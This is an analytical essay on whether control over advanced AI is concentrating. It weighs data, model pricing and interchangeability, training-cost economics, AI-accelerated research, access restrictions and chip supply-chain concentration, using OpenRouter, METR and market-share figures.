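Radsch thinks data sets should not be valued separately. Large technology companies combine data that their own products generate, data they license, data they collect from the web and data their models produce. Each kind makes the others more useful. A company with a popular assistant can see where the assistant fails, license or commission material to correct the fault, generate more examples with its model and release the improvement to the same users. Smaller rivals may be able to copy one of these steps but not the whole process.

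Radsch's review of public deals found that exclusive licences are extremely rare, and she concludes that licensed data are unlikely to be decisive as long as they stay rare. She thinks control over future data matters more. Google has 15 products with more than 500 million users each, and people upload over 500 hours of video to YouTube every minute. Google can train on those videos while telling other companies that doing so breaks YouTube's terms.

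Most of this is general consumer data, not specialised records. But Google also develops frontier models, so for the data it does control, both views imply that control over advanced AI would concentrate in the same company.

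## Are AI models becoming interchangeable?

AI models are becoming interchangeable only in part. Any given level of ability becomes cheap within a year or two, and customers can choose among hundreds of models. But they still pay about six times as much per token for closed models as for open-weight ones, and corporate spending is going to fewer developers.

If AI models were interchangeable, the market for them would resemble the market for petrol. Customers would switch whenever a rival became cheaper, so no supplier would lead for long. Equally good models would cost the same whatever the brand, and prices would fall towards the cost of running them.

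Most of the evidence comes from OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can use hundreds of models through one account. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) combines OpenRouter's public figures with records of firms' usage on Microsoft's Azure cloud service. Two of the paper's four authors work for Microsoft and a third is affiliated with Amazon, and both companies sell access to models.

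### Cheaper ability, steady prices

Demirer and colleagues found that the lowest price for a model about as good as GPT-4 fell roughly a thousandfold in two years, and the 2026 journal version, by Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis, gives the same figure. A passage from that version, quoted in asator's *LLMs werden radikal billiger*, compares this with long-distance phone calls, which took 15 years to become about 90 percent cheaper after deregulation in the 1990s, and with computing, which better chips made roughly a hundred times cheaper per decade. AI prices fell faster because developers learned to get the same ability from smaller models, better hardware and software made models cheaper to run, and sellers had to compete.

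Yet the average price customers paid hardly changed during 2025, because they switched to better models. Input tokens stayed near $1 per million, and output tokens moved between about $2 and $4 per million. In January, half of all tokens came from models scoring at least 30 out of 100 on an Artificial Analysis index that combines eight tests. By December, half came from models scoring at least 44.

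Suppose a law firm pays $1 per million tokens for a model that can summarise contracts. A year later, an equally good model costs 10 cents, but a new one at $1 can also redraft contracts. If the firm buys the new one, the average price it pays stays the same, even though the price of summarising contracts has fallen by 90 percent.

In 2025 the developers of closed models rarely cut a model's price after launch. Instead, they released a better model at about the same price, as Anthropic did with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude 4 Sonnet. OpenAI broke this pattern in summer 2026. On 30 July, three weeks after introducing GPT-5.6, it cut the price of the smallest version, Luna, by about 80 percent, to $0.20 per million input tokens and $1.20 per million output tokens. It also cut the price of the mid-range version, Terra, by 20 percent. On 21 August it cut the price of the flagship, Sol, by 20 percent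 for input and 33 percent for output, until at least 21 November, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock announces reduced pricing for OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol* (2026).

OpenAI attributed the July cuts to efficiency, saying that better low-level code had reduced the cost of serving the models by 20 percent (quoted in Willison, 2026). That saving can explain only part of an 80 percent price cut. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) points to pressure from cheap Chinese open-weight models, and Reuters' *OpenAI Cuts Developer Pricing For Frontier GPT-5.6 Sol Model* (2026) mentions competition from Anthropic and Chinese developers. The cuts were deepest for the smallest model, where customers have the most alternatives.

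### New models, familiar suppliers

Anthropic, Google and xAI each had the largest share of OpenRouter's tokens at some point in 2025. The ten most popular models in December accounted for about 60 percent of usage, and none of them had existed in February.

Customers leave suppliers less readily than this turnover suggests, because they can change models every few months and still pay the same company. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, usage of Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell by nearly as much as usage of the new model rose, while usage of OpenAI's GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash hardly changed.

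In 2025, OpenRouter was also more concentrated within individual fields than as a whole, because different models led in different fields. Programming, health and marketing each scored between 3,000 and 5,000 on the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, about the level that two or three equal competitors would produce. Translation scored close to 8,000.

Switching models can be quick. After the July price cut, Willison moved a live demonstration site from Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite to Luna. A hospital would need longer because its staff would have to rewrite their instructions and check the new model's letters against old cases. In Xu and colleagues' model, this kind of experience keeps deployers with their current supplier.

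Firms on Azure started using more models between mid-2023 and mid-2025. The share using only one in a given month fell from over three-quarters to slightly more than half. But among the firms using several in June 2025, most sent over 90 percent of their tokens to one model. Demirer and colleagues infer that firms were mostly trying out the others. Nearly all the widely used models on Azure at the time also came from OpenAI, so a firm using two models was often still using only one developer's models.

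A firm can use mostly one model at a time and still switch often. It can test five models in March, send nearly all its work to the best one, and move that work to another in June. It can also compare prices each time, so suppliers may feel some pressure even from customers who seldom split their work.

### Paying more for the same score

In December 2025, open-weight models cost 87 percent less than closed models with the same score (Demirer et al.). Any company with enough chips can host an open-weight model, so hosts compete on price. In 2025, 16 companies offered DeepSeek-V3, while only OpenAI and Microsoft offered GPT-5 (Nagle and Yue, 2025, *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*).

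Open-weight models attracted a minority of usage despite their low prices. Demirer and colleagues write in their paper's introduction that these models accounted for less than 30 percent of OpenRouter's tokens throughout 2025. However, their weekly data show the share rising from about 25 percent in January to 45 percent in August, then falling back to 25 percent in December as xAI's closed models became popular.

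Nagle and Yue found that open-weight models accounted for 21 percent of tokens between May and September 2025 but only 4 percent of spending, because their tokens cost about 16 percent as much as those of closed models. The open-weight models that customers used scored about 90 percent as high as the closed ones on a test of graduate-level science.

Nagle and Yue also looked for closed models that were more expensive and scored lower than an available open-weight model. If customers of those models had switched, average prices would have fallen by more than 70 percent. Nagle and Yue estimate that switching would have saved $24.8 billion across the market in 2025, with a range of $20.1 billion to $48.3 billion depending on the method.

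This is a large extrapolation, because OpenRouter handled less than 1 percent of the market. It also assumes that customers care only about price and what the tests measure. Nagle, who is affiliated with the Linux Foundation as well as MIT, and Yue acknowledge that other factors may influence customers' choices, such as switching costs, trust in a brand or reluctance to use foreign models. Their data can't show which of these matters most.

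Test scores may also make open-weight models look better than they are. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks. Open-weight models were about four to six months behind closed models on tests with public questions, but eight to ten months behind on tests with private questions. Some closed models that looked like poor value may therefore have been better at customers' actual work, in which case the $24.8 billion estimate is too high.

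Hosts of the same open-weight model charged very different prices, and a 1 percent price cut raised a host's usage by only about 1.1 percent. In a market like petrol, the cheapest seller would win far more customers. Speed explains some of the difference, since about one host in seven was more than five times as fast as the slowest host of the same model. OpenRouter's software also chooses the host for many requests, so the usage estimate partly reflects its rules rather than customers' choices.

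### Sixty percent of tokens, 88 percent of spending

Usage moved sharply towards open-weight models in 2026. Chinese models, most of them open-weight, processed about 60 percent of the tokens that US companies used through OpenRouter in July, up from less than 10 percent a year earlier (eWeek, *Chinese AI Models Capture 60% of U.S. Business Token Usage on OpenRouter*, 2026). Another estimate for early July was 63 percent. Minevich's *The AI 'death zone' is here* (2026) puts their share of the whole platform at more than 60 percent. In the week to 22 November, six Chinese models alone processed 111 trillion of OpenRouter's 210 trillion tokens, or 53 percent (Yicai Global, *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter*, 2026).

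In September, the World Economic Forum's *Open-weight AI* (2026) repeated a very different estimate, that three providers account for about 88 percent of US enterprises' use of AI models. The estimate comes from *2025: The State of Generative AI in the Enterprise* (Tully, Redfern and colleagues, 2025), published by the investment firm Menlo Ventures. It gave Anthropic 40 percent, OpenAI 27 percent and Google 21 percent, while Chinese open-weight models had only 1 percent.

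The two figures measure different things:

| | 60 percent for Chinese models | 88 percent for three providers |
|---|---|---|
| Customers | US companies using OpenRouter, which attracts many start-ups and app developers | US enterprises, from a survey of 495 decision-makers |
| Date | July 2026 | November 2025 |
| Measure | Tokens | Estimated spending |

Market share depends heavily on whether it is measured in tokens or spending. If closed models' tokens cost six times as much as open-weight models' tokens, open-weight models with 60 percent of tokens receive only 20 percent of spending. Automated agents also inflate token counts, because they may reread their own work dozens or hundreds of times during one task. OpenRouter's *State of AI 2026* (2026) reports that agents sent 79 percent of its tokens by November 2026, up from 19 percent in December 2025.

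Open-weight models' share of spending on OpenRouter has nonetheless grown too, from the 4 percent that Nagle and Yue found in mid-2025 to 28 percent in October 2026. They processed about 70 percent of paid tokens that month, so closed models' tokens still cost about six times as much on average, the same ratio as in 2025, even though customers had moved toward the cheaper open models.

Large companies seem to have moved in the other direction. Anthropic and OpenAI had a combined share of 67 percent in the Menlo survey and, by Nicolas's figures, 86 percent the following year. *China's cheap AI flood* (Cheng, 2026) reports that Airbnb, though known for using Chinese models, told CNBC that it relies mainly on American ones and makes only limited use of Chinese open-weight models.

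The spending estimates also have weaknesses. Menlo has invested in both Anthropic and OpenRouter. A survey by another investment firm, a16z, put OpenAI's share of enterprise spending at about 56 percent, roughly twice Menlo's estimate. The surveys differ on which developer leads, but both suggest that a few developers receive most of the spending.

### The lag behind the frontier

The research group Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. In October 2025, it had estimated a lag of about three months. Earlier, the average lag on the science test that Nagle and Yue used had fallen from 27 weeks in the first half of 2024 to 13 weeks in the first half of 2025. The lag seems to have stopped shrinking since, though the two measures aren't identical.

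Open-weight models are further behind in some skills. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a lag of six to seven months in cybersecurity in October 2026, and about seven months on a test of reasoning about furniture assembly. The UK's AI Security Institute found a lag of four to seven months in cybersecurity, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026).

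A model that is only months behind the best ones can still be much less capable. Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, scored 151.6 on Epoch AI's capability index. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had beaten that score five months earlier, but three days after Kimi K2.6 came out, OpenAI released a model that scored 159.4. The average gap since January was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart.

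Moonshot's next model, Kimi K3, came closer. According to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026), it beat GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 of the 35 benchmarks for which Moonshot published results in July, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on 12. Moonshot chose which results to publish, so the comparison probably favours its model. Even so, a customer whose work resembles one of the 12 tests on which Kimi K3 beat Claude Fable 5 may have no reason to pay for Anthropic's closed model.

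### How rivals catch up

AI developers can learn from what their rivals publish. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 reasoning model in January 2025, it published the weights and a paper describing the training, including methods that had failed. A rival could copy the approach without repeating the failures. Developers can also start from another company's weights, as Cursor did with Kimi K2.5.

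Employees take unpublished knowledge with them when they change jobs. Anthropic's founders, for example, had worked at OpenAI. A researcher who has run a large training project knows which choices wasted months of computing, and a new employer benefits from that experience even if the researcher brings no documents. This is one reason Google paid so much in the deal that brought Noam Shazeer back.

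Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. The developer sends the stronger model many questions and fine-tunes its own model to produce similar answers. At Sol's August price of $20 per million output tokens, a million answers of 2,000 tokens each would cost only $40,000. OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict the use of their models' outputs to build competing models, but distillation is common and not in itself illegal.

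In September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an industrial scale, The Next Web reported. An unnamed US official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones, but two people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters that it was one factor among several.

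The dispute matters because developers can make distillation harder. A rival has to use a model to copy its answers, and the developer can hide the model's reasoning or block suspicious accounts. Guarding access more closely could lengthen American developers' lead if distillation is the main way Chinese companies catch up, but it would change little if those companies rely mostly on published methods and their own research.

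The measured lags don't settle the question. Open-weight models do worse on private tests than on public ones. This could be because distillation copies the look of good answers better than the underlying skill, or because developers tuned their models to the public tests.

### Is the foundation model era over?

A foundation model is a large general-purpose model that other companies build products on. Some people argue that the foundation model era is over, meaning that training the best model no longer brings lasting profit or power because a cheaper one will do. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) made a similar argument after the release of Kimi K3, warning that cheap, customisable Chinese models could turn America's leading models into expensive niche products.

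Usage data partly supports this argument. In December 2025, about 90 percent of OpenRouter's tokens came from models that scored 60 or less on the Artificial Analysis index, although the best available model scored above 70. Demirer and colleagues conclude that for many uses the extra ability of frontier models isn't worth the higher price. A four-month-old open-weight model could do much of that work.

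The price data support Nicolas's reply that old capability becomes cheap while the newest stays valuable. GPT-4-level ability lost almost all its market value in two years, but customers then paid as much per token for better models. In December 2025, a model scoring 10 points higher on the index typically cost about 50 percent more. Open-weight models near the frontier can be expensive too, because large models need a lot of computing power even when the weights are free. Tunguz (2026) calculated in July that the median open-weight frontier model was only about 15 percent cheaper than GPT-5.2, assuming nine input tokens for every output token.

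Programming is the best test of the reply, because it is where customers have the most reason to pay for more capable models. Tully and colleagues expected programmers to keep paying more for better performance, and estimated that Anthropic received 54 percent of enterprise spending on models for coding in late 2025. But by then, the model programmers used most on OpenRouter was xAI's Grok Code Fast 1, which is fast and cheap. The two findings cover different customers, but both could also hold within a single firm that used the cheap model for routine edits and paid for a better one when a mistake would cost more than the tokens.

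## Why might the most capable models concentrate control?

The most capable models could concentrate control if only a few companies can afford to train them, or if the company with the best model can use it to build the next one faster. Training costs have risen steeply, but so has the revenue that pays for them. AI is also speeding up research at the leading laboratories, though the published measurements don't show whether it helps the leader more than its rivals.

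### One large cost and many small ones

*Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024) starts from the costs of a general-purpose model. The developer pays a large sum once to train the model, however many customers it later serves. Adapting the model to a particular use costs much less, and answering one more request costs very little. The computing power used to train Google's Gemini Ultra in 2023 cost about $130 million. In late 2024, OpenAI charged $1 for 100,000 tokens of GPT-4o's output, which was probably close to the cost of producing them. The same model can draft letters, plan holidays and check code, so a developer can spread the cost of training over many industries.

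A natural monopoly is a market that one firm can serve at lower total cost than two or more firms could. Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, give the formal condition. If C(Q) is the cost of producing a quantity Q, and Q₁ and Q₂ are two firms' shares of that quantity, then

C(Q₁ + Q₂) < C(Q₁) + C(Q₂)

Suppose training a model costs F, each unit of use costs c, and customers use Q units in total. One firm serving the whole market pays F + cQ. Two firms together pay 2F + cQ, because each must train its own model. If training costs $10 billion and running the models for all customers costs $5 billion, one firm spends $15 billion and two spend $25 billion. If training costs only $1 billion, the totals are $6 billion and $7 billion, so a second firm adds $1 billion instead of $10 billion.

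The condition can fail when a firm runs out of capacity. In Goldstein and Salib's example, once a ping-pong ball factory is running at full capacity, a second company may be able to build the next factory more cheaply than the first factory's owner could. A developer that has run out of chips might be in the same position.

### How many developers fit?

Even in a natural monopoly, several firms can survive if customers pay enough to cover all their training costs. Suppose developers together have $60 billion a year left for training after paying to run their models. If each must spend $10 billion a year to stay at the frontier, the market can support six firms. If the cost of training triples to $30 billion the next year while the money available for it doubles to $120 billion, the market can support only four. After a second year of the same growth it can support two, and after a third year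 only one.

Korinek and Vipra worry that a market of a given size can support fewer and fewer developers as spending on computing power for frontier models rises. They cite an estimate that this spending had grown about 3.1-fold a year. They think this trend helps explain why Inflection, Adept and Character.AI effectively gave up their independence in 2024, in deals with Microsoft, Amazon and Google.

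But the result reverses if the market grows faster than the cost of training. If training costs triple to $30 billion and the market quadruples to $240 billion, the market can support eight firms instead of six. Korinek and Vipra say it is unclear which will grow faster.

So far revenue has kept up with training costs. Todd calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the revenue of frontier AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in the first part of 2026. If training costs had kept growing 3.1-fold a year, the revenue growth in 2025 would have made room for about 50 percent more firms. This is only a rough guide, because revenue also has to pay for running the models. Growth also differed between companies, with OpenAI's revenue growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's about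 tenfold. A smaller developer whose sales only doubled would have found the frontier harder to afford.

How much money firms have left for training also depends on how hard they compete. If six frontier models were interchangeable, competition would push prices too low to pay for the next round of training. Korinek and Vipra report that many observers thought prices were already near that point in 2024. This competition could therefore reduce the number of frontier developers, leaving those with patient investors or profits from another business, as Google has from search.

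Goldstein and Salib think differences between AI products make concentrated control less likely. Someone might prefer Claude for writing code and ChatGPT for mathematics, and pay for both.

### Using the best model to build the next one

Korinek and Vipra's second mechanism is a feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research. A laboratory with a better internal model can write code and run experiments faster, so it finishes its next model sooner, and that model speeds up work on the one after it. The leader can keep widening its lead as long as further progress doesn't become difficult too quickly. In the extreme case, a laboratory whose model improved itself without human help would outpace every rival.

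AI that speeds up AI research widens a lead only if it speeds up the leader more than its followers. Suppose one laboratory is six months behind another and both work at the same pace. If AI doubles the pace of both, the follower will reach the leader's present level in three months instead of six, so the lead shrinks in calendar time.

If AI lets the leader work at twice the old pace and the follower, which starts six months behind, at one and a half times, then in a year the leader makes what used to be 24 months of progress and the follower makes 18. The gap grows to 12 months of progress at the old pace, which the follower would need eight months to cover at its new pace.

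How much faster the leader gets depends partly on what it keeps to itself. A follower can often use the leader's released models, within their terms of use, but not the newer ones the leader's own researchers use. Korinek and Vipra suggest weakening the loop by giving outsiders quick access to the best tools and requiring laboratories to share research results, though they acknowledge that sharing could conflict with safety.

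### How much AI speeds up AI research

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, estimates how often the company's coding agents complete research tasks without human help. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the share rose from 23 percent in March to 46 percent in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13 to 35 percent, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). The agents succeeded at 79 percent of tasks involving monitoring training runs, but only 25 percent of those involving writing the code that serves models to users.

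METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures progress by a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need to do the tasks that the model completes half the time. In March 2025 the longest time horizon was about an hour. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that public models now have time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with answers that can be checked. On METR's largely software tasks, the time horizon doubles about every 3.6 months.

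Models do worse on work that needs judgement. METR asked them to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Neither OpenAI's figures nor METR's time horizons show that any company's lead is widening. OpenAI's figures cover only one company, and Anthropic's or Google's agents may have improved just as much over the same months. METR measured time horizons for public models, which trailing companies can use too.

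To find out, we would need to compare how much AI speeds up research at a leading laboratory and at one behind it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provides one side of the comparison. Its central estimate, as summarised in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), is that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. AI's contribution to research probably accounts for most of the acceleration, and METR observed no bottleneck that would stop the pace from increasing further.

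METR could not publish most of the evidence it found most informative because Anthropic redacted it, describing the redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." Anthropic evidently thinks it knows things about research that would help its rivals. That is a reason to believe it has a lead in this area, but it doesn't show whether the lead is growing.

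Faster coding may also speed up research less than one would expect. In an earlier report of the same name, published in September, OpenAI cautioned that research has many potential bottlenecks and that overall progress probably wouldn't keep pace with its measures of agents' work. The discussion of a post by Kwa, a METR researcher, includes a simple example. If coding takes half of researchers' time and nothing can speed up the other half, even instant coding would at most double their output.

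A better coding model speeds up only the coding part of research, which limits how much a leader gains from it. Suppose coding takes half of the time researchers spend on a project, and the leader's model makes coding ten times faster while the follower's makes it five times faster. The leader's researchers now need 55 percent of the time they used to need (50 percent for other work and 5 percent for coding), and the follower's need 60 percent. The leader codes twice as fast but finishes projects only about 9 percent faster. If models also learn to choose good experiments and interpret the results, a better model will give the leader a larger advantage.

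Automated research is also expensive. OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, and the heaviest users as much as $23,000, according to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026). At $2,400 a day each, 1,000 researchers would use $600 million of AI in 250 working days. OpenAI doesn't pay list prices because it runs its own models, but a follower that relies on another company's models has to pay the price that company sets. Automated research may therefore add to the fixed cost of keeping up.

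### Deciding who gets the model

A developer can also exercise control by refusing to sell. Vipra and Korinek (2023) point out in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, an earlier version of their analysis, that a provider competing with businesses built on its model may have a motive to cut them off. A developer can also favour some customers by giving them early access. OpenAI gave Duolingo, Stripe and Morgan Stanley access to GPT-4 before its general release, while their competitors had to wait.

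In April 2026 Anthropic restricted access to a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, because it was much better at hacking than earlier models. Anthropic gave it to selected organisations through a programme called Project Glasswing so they could secure their software. Epoch AI's June review of the public evidence, *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend. The practical gain in finding flaws was less clear.

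On 9 June Anthropic released a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, for general use, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. Until then, Anthropic had decided for about two months which organisations could use this class of model to protect themselves, and other companies had to wait, whatever they were willing to pay. Anthropic restricted access for safety reasons, but the decision still shows how much control a developer can have without a monopoly.

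Korinek and Vipra suggest that general-purpose models may eventually need non-discrimination rules like those for electricity, which give similar customers similar terms. Such a rule could stop a developer from cutting off a competitor. But strictly applying it to Mythos Preview might have forced Anthropic to choose between offering the model to possible attackers and withholding it from the people who needed to fix their software.

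Developers may also keep a model entirely to themselves. Axios reported on 24 November 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI both hold models far more powerful than their public ones. Many employees no longer believe the strongest models can be released safely, and staff are debating whether to keep future frontier models internal. Anthropic told Axios that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe.

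Comparisons between public models can understate how far ahead the leading laboratories are, because they leave out unreleased models. The four-month lag of open-weight models, for instance, doesn't account for models that outsiders can't test. A developer that keeps its best model private gives up some of the revenue that pays for training. But it can still use the model in its own research, while rivals can neither use it in theirs nor distil it. If research by AI compounds, a laboratory would gain the most from it by keeping its models private.

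### First place keeps changing hands

Public rankings give little evidence that one developer is pulling far ahead. On 27 October, Artificial Analysis (2026) put Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 first on its new index with 58 points, one ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. A day later, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon took first place, although only selected users had access to it. By 17 November, Anthropic was first again, this time with Claude Fable 5.2, and OpenAI's new GPT-6.2 Astra was second (Artificial Analysis, *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, 2026).

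The ranking of models also depends on the test. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, biology and law. Artificial Analysis's October index combines nine tests, and five companies each had a model that led at least one of them.

Vipra and Korinek's first version, in September 2023, described a strong tendency towards natural monopoly among the most advanced models. OpenAI's GPT-4 was then well ahead. By November 2024, sixteen laboratories had produced models that beat the original GPT-4, and Korinek and Vipra described the competition as fierce. xAI had entered the top three within 17 months of its founding. In users' blind comparisons of answers, the top-ranked model was expected to beat the second-ranked one only about 55 percent of the time.

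This is good evidence against lasting control by a single developer, but weaker evidence against control by a small group. Anthropic and OpenAI had the top five models on the October index, and Google had the sixth. If three companies take turns in first place, a customer who always needs the best model can switch suppliers but still depends on one of the three. A government could also restrict access to the best models by pressuring only a few companies.

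As the OpenRouter data showed, many customers don't need the best model. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* lists a score of 65 at an average cost of $26.54 per task. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol scored 55 in October at $1.27 per task. Fable 5.2 scores ten points higher at about 21 times the price. Kan and colleagues say that it already isn't worth paying for on many tasks, which is why they left fields such as government and real estate out of their test.

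These prices also complicate the claim that serving one more user is cheap. A single request may cost little, but an agent working for hours on a difficult problem uses a lot of computing power. The more a developer spends on running its models, the smaller the share of its costs it can spread over more customers.

### Cheap followers

Goldstein and Salib reject the natural monopoly argument mainly because training costs are small compared with the market. They cite speculation that training GPT-5 cost about $1 billion, and put the yearly cost of running ChatGPT at perhaps $5 billion. OpenAI expected more than $13 billion in revenue in 2025. A second developer would have to spend the $1 billion again, so the formal condition for a natural monopoly could still hold, but a market of that size can easily cover the extra cost.

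Followers can also pay less than the leader did. Goldstein and Salib cite an estimate that the cost of training a model to a given level halves every eight months. At that rate, a model that costs $1 billion to train today would cost $500 million in eight months and $125 million in two years. They compare the leader to a railway whose rivals could lay the same track at a cost that halved every eight months.

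Goldstein and Salib's main example is DeepSeek's V3 model, which outperformed the original GPT-4. GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million to train, while DeepSeek put V3's training cost at just over $5 million. Critics objected that DeepSeek's figure left out the research needed to find such a cheap method. Goldstein and Salib reply that OpenAI's figure leaves out research too, and that anyone can now use the method DeepSeek published.

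Even without better methods, a follower can train with much less computing power than the leader and lose little capability, because capability rises slowly with computing power. If a model's error rate is proportional to C^−0.05, where C is the computing power used in training, a developer that uses a tenth as much gets an error rate only about 12 percent higher. That difference may not matter for summarising contracts, but it could matter in a long task where one more mistake makes the whole result useless.

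Vipra and Korinek also expected intense competition behind the frontier, so they agree with Goldstein and Salib about older capabilities but disagree about how much power the newest ones confer. Goldstein and Salib think a leader can charge monopoly prices only for what no cheaper model can yet do, and only for a short time. They consider that desirable because temporary profits reward the developer for taking the risk. But cheaper training also helps the leader, which can spend the same $1 billion on a more capable successor.

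Goldstein and Salib's argument is also about prices and profits, so it doesn't rule out other kinds of power. They describe a future in which four AI companies each take in $10 trillion a year but keep only about 1 percent of it as profit because competition is so fierce, and they still call these companies immensely powerful.

### When a few months might be enough

A lead of a few months could still matter if it compounds. Korinek and Vipra say this depends on how quickly progress gets harder. Goldstein and Salib argue that followers can catch up cheaply, but the falling costs they cite come from a period when laboratories published many of their methods and sold their best models. Catching up would be harder if the leaders kept both to themselves.

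A short lead could also matter if it produces something that lasts longer than the lead. If a company uses its model to find a promising drug in March and patents it, rivals that have equally good models by July are too late, and the patent can last 20 years. Spies who use a better hacking model to enter a foreign network in March may still be inside when the other side has a model just as good.

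However, a better model doesn't remove the other steps. The drug still has to go through clinical trials, which take years and often fail. Defenders can use a head start too, and Project Glasswing gave them one. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 until the Soviet Union tested one in 1949, but those four years didn't give it lasting control over its rival. A laboratory with a four-month lead would have much less time, and it would need cooperation from a government that might prefer to take control of the model itself.

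## Do chips, cloud services and distribution matter more than either?

Chips and cloud services do more than data or models to determine who can build advanced AI, and distribution often determines who can sell it. Suppliers of the most advanced chips face far less competition than model developers do, and the US government already uses its power over chips to slow foreign developers. But a chip supplier has almost no control over how a model behaves once it is running.

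### Profiting from an invention that others can copy

In 1986 the economist David Teece explained why inventors often earn less from their inventions than other firms do. One factor is appropriability, or how well the inventor can use patents or secrecy to keep others from using the new knowledge. Another is who owns the complementary assets, the things an innovation needs to earn money, such as factories, computing power or a sales channel. If an invention is easy to copy and those assets are scarce, most of the profit goes to whoever owns the assets.

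Suppose ten start-ups write equally good software for drafting discharge letters. Each could supply a hospital for $20,000 a year, and the hospital would pay up to $100,000. If doctors will only use software that appears inside their existing record system, the start-ups have to compete for access to that system. The company that sells it can then pick one start-up, pay it slightly more than $20,000 and keep nearly $80,000, even though the start-up created the software.

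In *Old Moats for New Models* (2024), Azoulay, Krieger and Nagaraj apply Teece's idea to generative AI. They doubt that patents or secrecy will keep capable rivals out for long. Google published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017. Developers can keep their weights secret, and much of the craft of training is hard to write down, but such knowledge leaks. In March 2023, a week after Meta began accepting researchers' requests to use its Llama model, somebody posted the weights online. By the end of that year, nearly 30 percent of the language models introduced by start-ups and academic groups were built on Llama or its direct descendants.

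Azoulay and colleagues expect complementary assets to decide who dominates. They list six: computing facilities, the means to serve a model to many users, expertise in safety and governance, benchmarks, training data, and user feedback. The data view is based on the last two, so this third answer also includes data, as one scarce asset among several.

The owners of these assets could confine newcomers to what Azoulay and colleagues call the application layer, where companies sell products built on somebody else's model, much as app developers depend on Apple's and Google's phone systems. They could do this in several ways:

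- Computing power is expensive. In early 2024 Meta was planning to have 350,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, worth roughly $10 billion. A start-up that can't afford its own chips has to rent them, possibly from a company with a competing model.
- The owner of a web browser can make its own assistant the default and improve the answers with the user's location and browsing history. In search, defaults mattered more than better data.
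- If the law requires licences for training data, or regulators expect costly safety work, established companies can pay for it more easily.

Azoulay and colleagues also worry that companies building products on AI models may innovate less. A start-up has less reason to spend years perfecting software for hospitals if the model's developer can raise the price of the model or copy the software once it succeeds.

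They thought the best hope for competition might be a "rogue" technology giant that published its models for its own reasons, such as attracting researchers and getting outsiders' improvements for free. They had Meta in mind and doubted that its openness would last. Chinese companies have since become major suppliers of open-weight models, but anyone who wants to run these models still needs chips. Google's Android is also nominally open source, yet it has led to hardly any new phone operating systems.

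The prediction has held up only partly. xAI, DeepSeek and Moonshot all trained leading models after other companies supposedly controlled Azoulay and colleagues' six assets, so newcomers can still get beyond applications. But xAI did it by buying enormous amounts of computing power, and OpenAI and Anthropic have taken billions of dollars from Microsoft, which sells cloud services. Newcomers could enter if somebody gave them access to the scarce assets, which is close to what Teece's theory predicts.

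### From models to minerals

In *Artificial Intelligence*, Akimitsu (2026) compared these assets by calculating the Herfindahl-Hirschman index at each stage of the supply chain, mostly from industry estimates available in July 2026. US authorities treat a market with an index above 1,800 as highly concentrated.

| Layer | Share of the largest suppliers | Index |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier models, by number released (2025) | | about 490 |
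| Use of models on OpenRouter | 19% for the largest | 1,149 |
| Cloud services | 63% for the top three | 1,410 |
| Chip design software | 74% for the top three | 2,030 |
| High-bandwidth memory | about 57% for the largest of three | 4,174 |
| AI accelerators | 86% for one firm | not calculated |
| Advanced packaging | 90% for TSMC | 8,100 |
| Extreme-ultraviolet lithography | 100% for ASML | about 10,000 |

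An accelerator is a chip that trains and runs AI models. The firm with 86 percent must be Nvidia, and its share alone makes the index for accelerators at least 86², or 7,396. High-bandwidth memory sits beside the accelerator and feeds it data. Advanced packaging joins the two, and the Taiwanese company TSMC does most of it. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the lithography machines that print the finest circuits.

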